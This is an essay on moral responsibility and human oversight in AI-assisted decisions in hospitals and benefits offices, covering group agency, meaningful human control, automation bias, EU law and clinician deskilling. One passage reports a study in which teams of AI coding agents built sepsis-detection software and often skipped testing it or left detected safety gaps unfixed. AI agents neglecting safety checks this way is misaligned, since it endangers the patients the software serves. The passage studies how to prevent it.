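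So the navy can decide who is accountable for a fix without deciding whose thinking produced it. A hospital could do the same with a diagnosis. But the rule is fair to naval officers largely because of how the team works. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed surprisingly many errors, but the team caught and corrected virtually all of them itself. A wrong bearing makes the plotter's triangle larger, and team members can often overhear one another's mistakes. Sailors also start with the simplest jobs and move up, so a plotter who notices a bad bearing has usually taken bearings himself. A doctor who supervises software has never done the job the way the software does it, and she can't overhear its mistakes. A hospital can name her as the accountable person as easily as the navy names a captain, but she has fewer ways to catch an error in time.

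### Can the instruments share the blame?

In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) argues that an artifact gains moral status when it becomes deeply integrated into someone's thinking, but that this doesn't make it a moral agent. Tampering with Otto's notebook is therefore like tampering with his memory, while a traffic sign that merely helps a driver has no moral status. Neither object is an agent, because neither can form an intention.

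Heersmink thinks that Otto and his notebook form an agent, since Otto uses the notebook so fluently to carry out his own intentions. He doesn't think the same of many larger systems, such as some scientific laboratories, where no central person's intentions guide the work. But even when a person and a tool form one agent, he holds only the person responsible. Hanson argued that we already punish such combinations, for example when we suspend a reckless driver's licence and so separate the driver from the car. Heersmink replies that only the driver suffers from this, because it makes no difference to the car whether anyone uses it.

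Heersmink thinks groups of people can share responsibility. If a sailor forgets to calibrate his alidade and the ship hits a rock, he may share responsibility with the navigator and the captain, depending on navy policy. If the alidade malfunctions, Heersmink thinks it is reasonable to hold none of the three responsible. That verdict is harder to apply to AI. The software that missed one in five tumours near the heart performed just as expected from its developer's tests, so treating a miss as a malfunction would excuse people who knew about the weakness and did little about it.

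Heersmink's argument against punishing artifacts also raises a problem about organisations. A company can't feel a fine, just as a car can't feel a suspended licence, yet people often blame companies as well as their employees.

### Groups with views of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has some representation of how things are, has some aims, and can act on the two together. A group can meet these conditions through its rules and procedures, and its view can then differ from its members' views.

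For example, a hospital panel of three surgeons is allowed to operate only if a tumour is cancerous and the patient is strong enough for surgery.

| | Is it cancerous? | Is the patient strong enough? | Should we operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second surgeon | Yes | No | No |
| Third surgeon | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel accepts each of the two reasons for operating, but two of the three members think the panel shouldn't operate. If the panel votes on the reasons and then applies the rule, it will operate anyway. List and Pettit argue that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that we can't work out by counting its members' opinions on the same question.

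They then give three conditions for holding any agent responsible, whether it is a person or a group:

- It faces a morally significant choice.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A well-organised hospital can meet these conditions. Its committees can weigh evidence about a product, and it can decide how long its radiologists spend on each scan. A radiologist and her software don't meet them as a pair. When the two disagree, her decision stands, so the pair has no view that could differ from hers, and blaming the pair amounts to blaming her. If the hospital required a second examination whenever the software gave a high enough score, the outcome might differ from her view, but the rule would belong to the hospital. Most human-AI teams are likewise parts of a group agent and not group agents themselves.

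If a program replaced the third surgeon, the votes would add up the same way whether or not the program was an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List notes that companies and AI systems can both pursue goals without being human, and he tentatively argues that under certain conditions an AI system, like a company, could be a responsible moral agent. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if their builders had made them capable of moral agency or someone had arranged to take over the liability. Arranging liability would matter even if a system met all the conditions for blame, because a program, unlike a company, usually has no money to compensate its victims.

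Sven Nyholm takes a more conservative view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He accepts that some machines have limited agency, but says they act in collaboration with people who supervise them and remain responsible. Similarly, if a father robs a bank with his small son's help, the father is to blame even if the boy carried most of the money. To find the responsible people, Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows and who broadly understands how it works. With screening software, these questions have several answers. A radiologist can reject an alert, but only the hospital can withdraw the software, and only the developer can retrain it.

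### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. A responsibility gap can therefore arise even when no unpredictable machine is involved.

In March 1987, the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer in charge of loading didn't make sure they were shut, and the captain had no warning light on the bridge, although captains had asked the company for one. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed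 because English law then required them to show that a sufficiently senior person was guilty.

List and Pettit think such cases are a reason to hold the company itself responsible. Otherwise, people could organise their work so that nobody was ever guilty enough to blame, and they would have little reason to organise it better. Thompson was wary of blaming either the collective or whoever was at the top, and preferred to examine what each official did and what excuse he had. In the ferry case, both approaches seem right, because the sleeping crew member failed to carry out a specific duty and the company was at fault for the missing warning light.

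AI agents can now make up most of a team, and they seem to have a version of the same problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the patients in the test, so the agents had to trade safety against cost. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

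When teams of agents using Claude Mythos Preview wrote software to detect sepsis, its detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of software written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to notice that it would miss patients, and those that did notice were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, the gap was about 24 points, which fell to about 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the problem, though it is only a statistical adjustment, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

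Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead plus a written safety specification from the manager. Reviews of each coder's work and a group chat were unreliable, which fits a warning in *Cognition in the Wild* that more communication is not always better. The experiment covered only Claude models, and although it shows how to get a safety check done, it doesn't show who deserves blame if nobody does it. A named lead can still help with both, because if a person has the job and the authority to do it, we know whom to ask when it wasn't done.

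### Judgements that nobody owns

In the ferry case, investigators could establish who had done what, but that may be impossible when someone writes or reasons with a chatbot. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this contribution dissolution. For example, a finished report doesn't reveal whether the person wrote every sentence but got the main idea from the AI, or the AI wrote every sentence but followed the person's plan.

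Software that records each exchange can recover some of this history, but Ye argues that it can't determine who should answer for the result. In academic peer review, a reviewer might submit an objection that a chatbot suggested. The judgement is hers if she has checked it against the paper and can defend it. If she can't, it is what Ye calls an unowned judgement, even with a perfect record of its origin. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Detecting AI use doesn't show whether a reviewer understood her own review.

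Ye proposes that institutions choose certain judgements for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. For peer review, this might include the final recommendation but not the wording. The proposal resembles the navy's rule but adds the important requirement that the accountable person understand the judgement. It would work badly if the institution checked only for a signature, because the radiologist who approves 900 results a day could sign for all of them and still be unable to defend most.

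Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, doubt that ordinary collective responsibility can fill the gap. Most accounts require members to know that they belong to the collective, to intend the outcome together and to contribute to it. People who work with AI may not meet these requirements. In the Swedish screening study, for example, the radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI program's results, so they could hardly have intended to do each reading together with it. Lyreskog and colleagues put more weight on forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what people owe one another from now on. That is useful for preventing missed tumours, but a patient whose tumour was missed may also want to know whether someone wronged her.

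### What a company knows

An organisation can be to blame only if it knew, or should have known, enough about the harm. Courts have traditionally looked for this knowledge in people. Under the identification doctrine, which defeated the ferry prosecution, a company's mind is that of its most senior people. The collective knowledge doctrine allows courts to combine what different employees knew. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) proposes also counting what a company's computer systems can find out.

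Perrier gives each fact a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the company can find the fact quickly and reliably:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*T*₀)

Here *T* is the expected time or other resources needed to find the fact, *T*₀ is a reference value that depends on the context, and *e* is the chance of an error anywhere in the process. If the company has several ways of finding the fact, it gets the best of their scores. The company "knows" the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which can vary with the legal standard and what is at stake.

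We can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for the hospital's unread warning on page 60 of the manual. If an AI search of the manuals takes one minute and the reference time is ten minutes, the score is the chance of avoiding errors divided by 1.1. The search has a 5% chance of retrieving the wrong passage, a 4% chance of misstating it and a 2% chance of a mistake in the final check. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.89, which gives a score of 0.81. If an employee had to spend 40 hours reading paper manuals instead, the score would be about 0.004 even if she made no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.75, the hospital knows about the weak spot if it has the AI search, but not if it relies on the employee.

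A board that could have discovered a danger in a minute has a poor excuse for not knowing about it, and Perrier's proposal captures this. But it also brings back cognitive bloat, since the hospital would "know" thousands of facts that nobody had thought to look up. It seems more accurate to say that the hospital should have known about the weak spot, provided it had some reason to search. The score also depends heavily on the reference time and the threshold, which courts would have to choose. Perrier offers this as a proposal, not a description of current law. Even if courts adopted it, it would remove only the excuse of not knowing. They would still have to ask whether the hospital could have prevented the harm, and a high score for the hospital wouldn't show that the radiologist had heard of the weak spot.

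### An addition to individual responsibility

The fact that the hospital is also to blame for the missed tumour doesn't in itself make the radiologist less to blame, though the shorter reading time may partly excuse her.

Group responsibility should therefore add to individual responsibility without replacing it. It is needed when an organisation's rules cause a harm that no single member could reasonably have prevented. But a hospital acts only through people, and if it pays compensation without anyone having to explain the decision to cut reading times, the same managers may well make that decision again. Some human-AI teams don't belong to an organisation. A self-employed lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot can't share responsibility with a firm, and the chatbot can't bear any of it. The developer may be at fault if it hid a defect, but otherwise she alone is responsible for the brief.

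## What makes human oversight of an AI-assisted decision meaningful?

The self-employed lawyer is responsible for her brief because she could have read, checked and changed it. Someone whose whole job is to approve a machine's recommendations has less control than that. For example, a city's housing benefit office might use software to read each application and its bank statements, then recommend paying or refusing. A caseworker who has to approve or reject 300 of these recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Although her name is on every refusal letter, it is much less clear that she controls the refusals.

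### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners used it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), who offer a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person present, or "in the loop", is not enough. The person may be able to influence only the least important parts of the process, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

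The definition builds on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for blame, if the process that leads to it responds to good reasons for acting differently and is the person's own. Severe agoraphobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, because someone may see every reason to go outside and help a stranger and still be unable to. Brainwashing makes the process no longer the person's own. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin still meets this second requirement, because she chose to decide that way and can't shift responsibility to the coin.

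Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

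Whether a system tracks the facts that matter depends on what it would do if those facts were different. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can therefore give the right answer in nearly every ordinary case without tracking the facts that matter.

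The reasons can be those of people other than the operator. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is in a hurry is tracking the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war, has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable.

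The second condition extends the kind of tracing that links a drunk driver's crash to his earlier decision to drink. Here, responsibility can be traced to someone else, such as a designer, but one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. The hospital with the unread warning on page 60 had much the same problem, since only the developer knew about the weak spot and only the radiologist expected to answer for the report.

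### Three hundred approvals a day

Suppose a bank statement shows that an applicant for help with rent received a €2,000 loan from her sister. The benefits software counts all deposits as income, so it recommends a refusal, but the city council never meant people to lose this help because they had borrowed money. The software would make the same recommendation if the €2,000 were wages, so on its own it fails to track the relevant reason.

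The office as a whole could still track the difference between a loan and income, because the caseworker is part of the system too. If she would open the statement, see the word "loan" and reject the recommendation, the final decision responds to that difference. But she has only 96 seconds, so she will probably read just the software's summary. If the summary reports undeclared income, she has no reason to look further, and her power to reject the recommendation doesn't help this applicant.

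The office also fails the tracing condition. The caseworker knows that applicants will hold her responsible, but not that the software treats loans as income. The supplier's engineers know how it treats loans, but they think of refusals as the city's decisions. The manager who bought the software has looked only at its speed.

The office could meet both conditions with hardly any change to the caseworker's job. The supplier could teach the software to separate loans from wages, and a senior official could test it on unusual applications and accept responsibility for the results. Limiting what the system handles can also give people more control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't safely interact with cyclists. The benefits office could likewise send every application with an unusual deposit straight to a person who has time to read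 it.

After these changes, people who never see an individual application would have most of the control. This is helpful because it directs attention to those who can change the outcomes. It also means that the caseworker's approval never gave the office control, and that her name is on letters about decisions made mostly by other people.

### Disagreeing with part of one's own mind

Giving the caseworker more time might not be enough if she and the software had become one thinking system. Close coupling seems to conflict with oversight:

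1. To oversee a tool, a person has to be able to discover that it is wrong.
2. For that, she needs some evidence or judgement that doesn't come from the tool.
3. The more closely she is coupled to the tool, the more it shapes what she notices and considers.
4. So the better a tool qualifies as part of her mind, the less able she is to oversee it.

The conflict is worst for tools that meet the condition of automatic endorsement, since their users don't wonder whether an output is wrong. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, takes its title from the complaint that AI "only shows me one road". A doctor who is shown only one diagnosis may not feel that she is deferring to the software, because the diagnosis will seem right to her.

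Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Clark and Chalmers in support of their own account, and don't regard extending the mind into tools as a threat. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide. On their account, this whole process has to respond to reasons, so nobody has to stand apart from the tool at the moment of decision. But somebody still has to find out whether the process responds to reasons, and they need evidence from outside the process to do so.

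The best reply to the argument is that people check their own memories, as Michaelian pointed out, and their own reasoning. A bookkeeper adds up a column of figures from the top and then again from the bottom. A writer rereads her draft the next morning and finds a mistake in her reasoning. So a person can check something that is part of her mind against the rest of it. The argument's conclusion follows only if the tool shapes everything she could check it against.

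The reply succeeds against the general argument, but in practice a check is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the work being checked. The bookkeeper adds the column from the top and then checks it from the bottom, because people who repeat the same steps tend to repeat the same mistake. A caseworker who asks the software whether its own recommendation is correct lacks that independence, since the software may repeat its original error.

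Organisations don't usually rely on self-checking when a lot is at stake. Accountants can check their own sums, but companies still hire outside auditors. If software became part of a professional's thinking, her review of its output would be a self-check, and her employer would need a second reviewer who had not used the software on that case.

An employer can also help the professional keep her own point of view by having her form an opinion before she sees the software's output. The German radiologists read each mammogram without marks before any alert could appear. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes testing a similar arrangement for fact-checking, in which users see the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the system's verdict. The drawback is that this takes time. If the caseworker had to decide every application herself first, the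 software would save the office very little work.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

A person who can disagree with a machine may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. The caseworker shows this bias if she approves a mistaken refusal because the software recommended it, or overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no warning. Following the software is usually correct when it is right 95 times in 100, but it becomes a bias when she gives the output more weight than its record deserves, or skips a check that would have been worth making.

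*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists several reasons operators in the loop lack real control. The system may give them too little information or time, or present information in a way that biases them, and people tend to passively accept what an automated system offers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs.

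This loss of vigilance is hard to prevent because it is partly reasonable. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. If the software is wrong in 1 case out of 20, the caseworker spends on average about 40 minutes on checks for each error she has a chance of finding. If it is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000, she spends more than 33 hours. A caseworker who checks for four days and finds nothing will probably start to check less, and her manager may well approve.

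The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983, in a paper called "Ironies of automation". She was writing about factories and aircraft, but most of her ironies apply to the benefits office:

- Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on people for whatever they couldn't automate.
- They ask people to watch the machine for rare faults, although people can't concentrate for long on something where almost nothing happens.
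- They may have installed the machine because it decides better than people do, which makes it hard for people to recognise its bad decisions.
- They expect people to take over in the most difficult cases, although the machine has taken away the easier cases on which people used to practise.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Research on pilots supports her concern about lack of practice. Trattner cites evidence that pilots' flying skills decline in automated cockpits when they seldom practise them, especially mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures.

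Adding more warnings does not reliably improve human oversight. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, point out that badly designed automation can overwhelm operators with alerts as well as make them complacent. A caseworker who gets a warning on every second application will soon click past all of them.

### Do people and AI do better together?

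These problems would matter less if people with AI usually made better decisions than either would alone. Researchers can compare people who use AI with people who don't, or compare the person and AI together with whichever of them does better alone. The second comparison matters more for oversight when the AI could do the job by itself, because it shows whether the overseer adds anything.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better partner, the combination gained when the person was the stronger one and lost when the AI was. Margondai and colleagues put the gain at 0.46 standard deviations and the loss at 0.54. The combination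 also tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might mean that researchers were learning how to combine people and AI.

Newer evidence doesn't support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which it had included. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall in the older experiments was 0.23. If the better partner averages 80 points alone and the standard deviation is 10 points, a shortfall of 0.35 means the combination averages 76.5.

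This is the best current evidence, but it has limits. Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the machine. The shortfall fell to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that did include this test. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations, because taking the higher of two imprecise averages tends to overstate how well the better partner did. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, though a second AI system found no wrong figures when it checked 30 papers.

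The update also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 studies in medicine, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when cases passed from one to the other. These are associations across very different experiments, so dividing the work may not be what caused the improvement.

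AI explanations seem to help only under certain conditions. In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the earlier experiments and found that, when people also learned how their decisions had turned out, explanations were associated with the person and AI together outperforming either alone. Without this feedback, explanations were associated with losses in performance. The finding is tentative, but it makes sense, because people who never learn which explanations were wrong cannot tell good ones from bad ones. The caseworker rarely gets such feedback. A tenant who unfairly loses her benefit may appeal or simply move away, and the caseworker who approved the refusal may not hear about either.

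Chess is often cited as proof that people and machines can do better together. Lazaros and colleagues say that in freestyle tournaments, where players could consult computers, the winning teams had the best methods of working with their machines, not the strongest players or computers. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person can now add little to their moves. Good teamwork can help a person and a machine do better together than either would alone, but this becomes harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

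### When a reviewer adds errors

A conscientious reviewer can make matters worse. Suppose the benefits software gets 5 of 100 applications wrong. The caseworker corrects 2 of these errors but also rejects 3 of the 95 correct recommendations because she thinks they are wrong. The office ends up with 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 wrong decisions, one more than if it had accepted every recommendation.

More generally, let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. Then:

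final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Her review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In the example, there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. She catches 40% of the errors, so she must wrongly override fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations to reduce errors overall. She wrongly overrides 3.2% of them, so her review adds more errors than it removes.

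The table lists some ways to change the result. In the last three rows, she catches errors and makes wrong overrides at the same rates as before, so some of the numbers are averages.

| Change | Software errors per 100 | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| She overrides only with clear evidence | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| She has time to catch more errors | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
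| She reviews only 20 doubtful cases, which contain 4 of the errors | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| The software is worse | 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| The software is better | 1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The last two rows fit the experiments, in which people improved the results of weak AI and worsened those of strong AI. This caseworker helps as long as the software gets more than about 7% of cases wrong. If the supplier lowers the error rate below that, her review becomes harmful even if she works the same way, so an office should test its reviewers again after every major update.

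The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. A manager who sees in the records that this caseworker rejected five recommendations may conclude that she is doing her job well. But a colleague who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves only five errors, fewer than she does.

He is still the wrong person to rely on. Suppose a faulty update makes the software wrong in 30 cases out of 100. He will approve all 30. If she still catches 40% of errors, she will correct 12 and wrongly override about 2 correct decisions, leaving 20 errors. Her review adds one error per 100 cases in a normal month and prevents about ten in a bad month, so it is worth having if at least one month in eleven is bad. Automation bias weakens this case, because she may catch fewer than 40% of errors after a long run of good months.

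Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the two mistakes she catches would have made families homeless, and her three wrong overrides each lead to a small overpayment, then the six errors left after her review are better than the original five. An office has to decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid before it can judge its reviewers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including software that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the provision on oversight, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

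- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output, and
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can make exceptions for police and border authorities.

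The first item on the list covers part of the tracing condition, and the fourth gives the overseer the power that the caseworker already has. The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because a caseworker who knows about the bias still has only 96 seconds for each case. The article sets no limit on how many cases one person may review, although a court might decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee 300 a day. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional methods of testing compliance don't easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether a caseworker would notice the loan.

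Article 14 does not apply yet. It would have taken effect for benefits software in August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons, which include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The new dates, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are:

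- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as deciding on benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The amendment also weakened a duty that matters for tracing. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard,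 on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might hope to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision, or by leaving the final step to another company.

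The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed off much of this second route in December 2023. *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decide what to do with its scores. The National Law Review reports that the court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it made no difference that people at the bank took part.

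The ruling is based on what determined the result, not on the job title of whoever made the last click. By the same reasoning, the benefits software may be making the decisions if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove this. If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who judged every case correctly without relying on it would still agree with it in 95% of cases. To distinguish her from someone who approves everything, the office has to find out what she does when the software is wrong. It could, for instance, include a few recommendations that it knows to be mistaken and correct the results before sending any letters.

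In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) says that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and links it to an €825 million fine for Uber.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2021 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Many governments have such rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* draws on his work for examples from Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa. His argument goes roughly as follows:

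1. The rules allow governments to use flawed or controversial algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the rules expect.
3. So the rules make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.

Green adds that the rules shift responsibility away from the agencies that buy the algorithms and the companies that make them. The caseworker may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little control over.

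The second step is the most open to dispute. People catch some errors, and a caseworker who catches 40% of them would be valuable in a month with many errors. The experiments also suggest that people can improve on the machine when they are better at the task than it is. But Green doesn't need to show that oversight always fails, because a rule that accepts any human approval as a safeguard, without evidence that it works, will legitimise bad systems along with good ones.

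He would keep human oversight, but before the public reviews a proposal, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by testing that its planned oversight will work. A city that found 5 errors without the caseworker and 6 with her could then no longer present her as the reason its software is safe. It would have to redesign her job, improve the software, or drop the plan. Such testing would be slow and costly, and a small city might not have enough applications with known right answers to do it well.

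Some people would want a human to decide about their home even if a machine made fewer mistakes, because they can explain their circumstances to a person. Green's objection does not apply to this reason for human involvement, but the caseworker's current job gives applicants very little chance to explain. The woman who borrowed €2,000 from her sister needs someone with the time to read her bank statement and the authority to change the decision. The office could provide that by moving the caseworker from approvals to appeals.

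## Do clinicians lose skill when they work with AI?

A caseworker who moves from approvals to appeals has to judge the hardest applications herself, and she may have had little practice since the software arrived. Bainbridge worried about this lack of practice in factories and aircraft. In medicine, researchers have studied it most closely in colonoscopy, where software can draw boxes around possible polyps. Hospitals already judge how well doctors search the bowel by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

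Suppose a doctor who uses the software finds fewer adenomas when it is off. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Deskilling.** She used to be able to find them, and has lost some of that ability through lack of practice.
- **Never-skilling.** She trained with the software and never learned to find them without it.
- **Lower effort.** She still has the ability, but she looks less carefully because she has got used to the boxes.

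*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the terms deskilling and never-skilling to Berzin and Topol, who also describe mis-skilling, in which a doctor learns bad habits from a tool's mistakes.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If doctors have lost skill, the loss should last for a while after the software is permanently removed, whereas effort could recover within days, once they know the software will no longer help them. Never-skilling, in which doctors never learn the skill in the first place, would show up only in a comparison of doctors who trained with the software and doctors who trained without it.

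### The Polish colonoscopies

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors regularly worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before installation, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

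The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Taken at face value, this means they found no adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

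On days with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%. Anyone who compared only days with and without it in early 2022 would have concluded that AI raised detection by about 3 percentage points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had AI as they did with it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way, because doctors in the comparison group had also been using it on other days.

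The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients were also about three years younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so some of the effect of age may remain. But a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

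Margondai and colleagues mention the further criticism that other measures of detection did not decline significantly, although we would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, much the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for this measure. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did stay level, though these are often large, and a doctor who looks less carefully will probably miss small growths first. So even if detection really did fall, the harm to patients may be smaller than the main result suggests.

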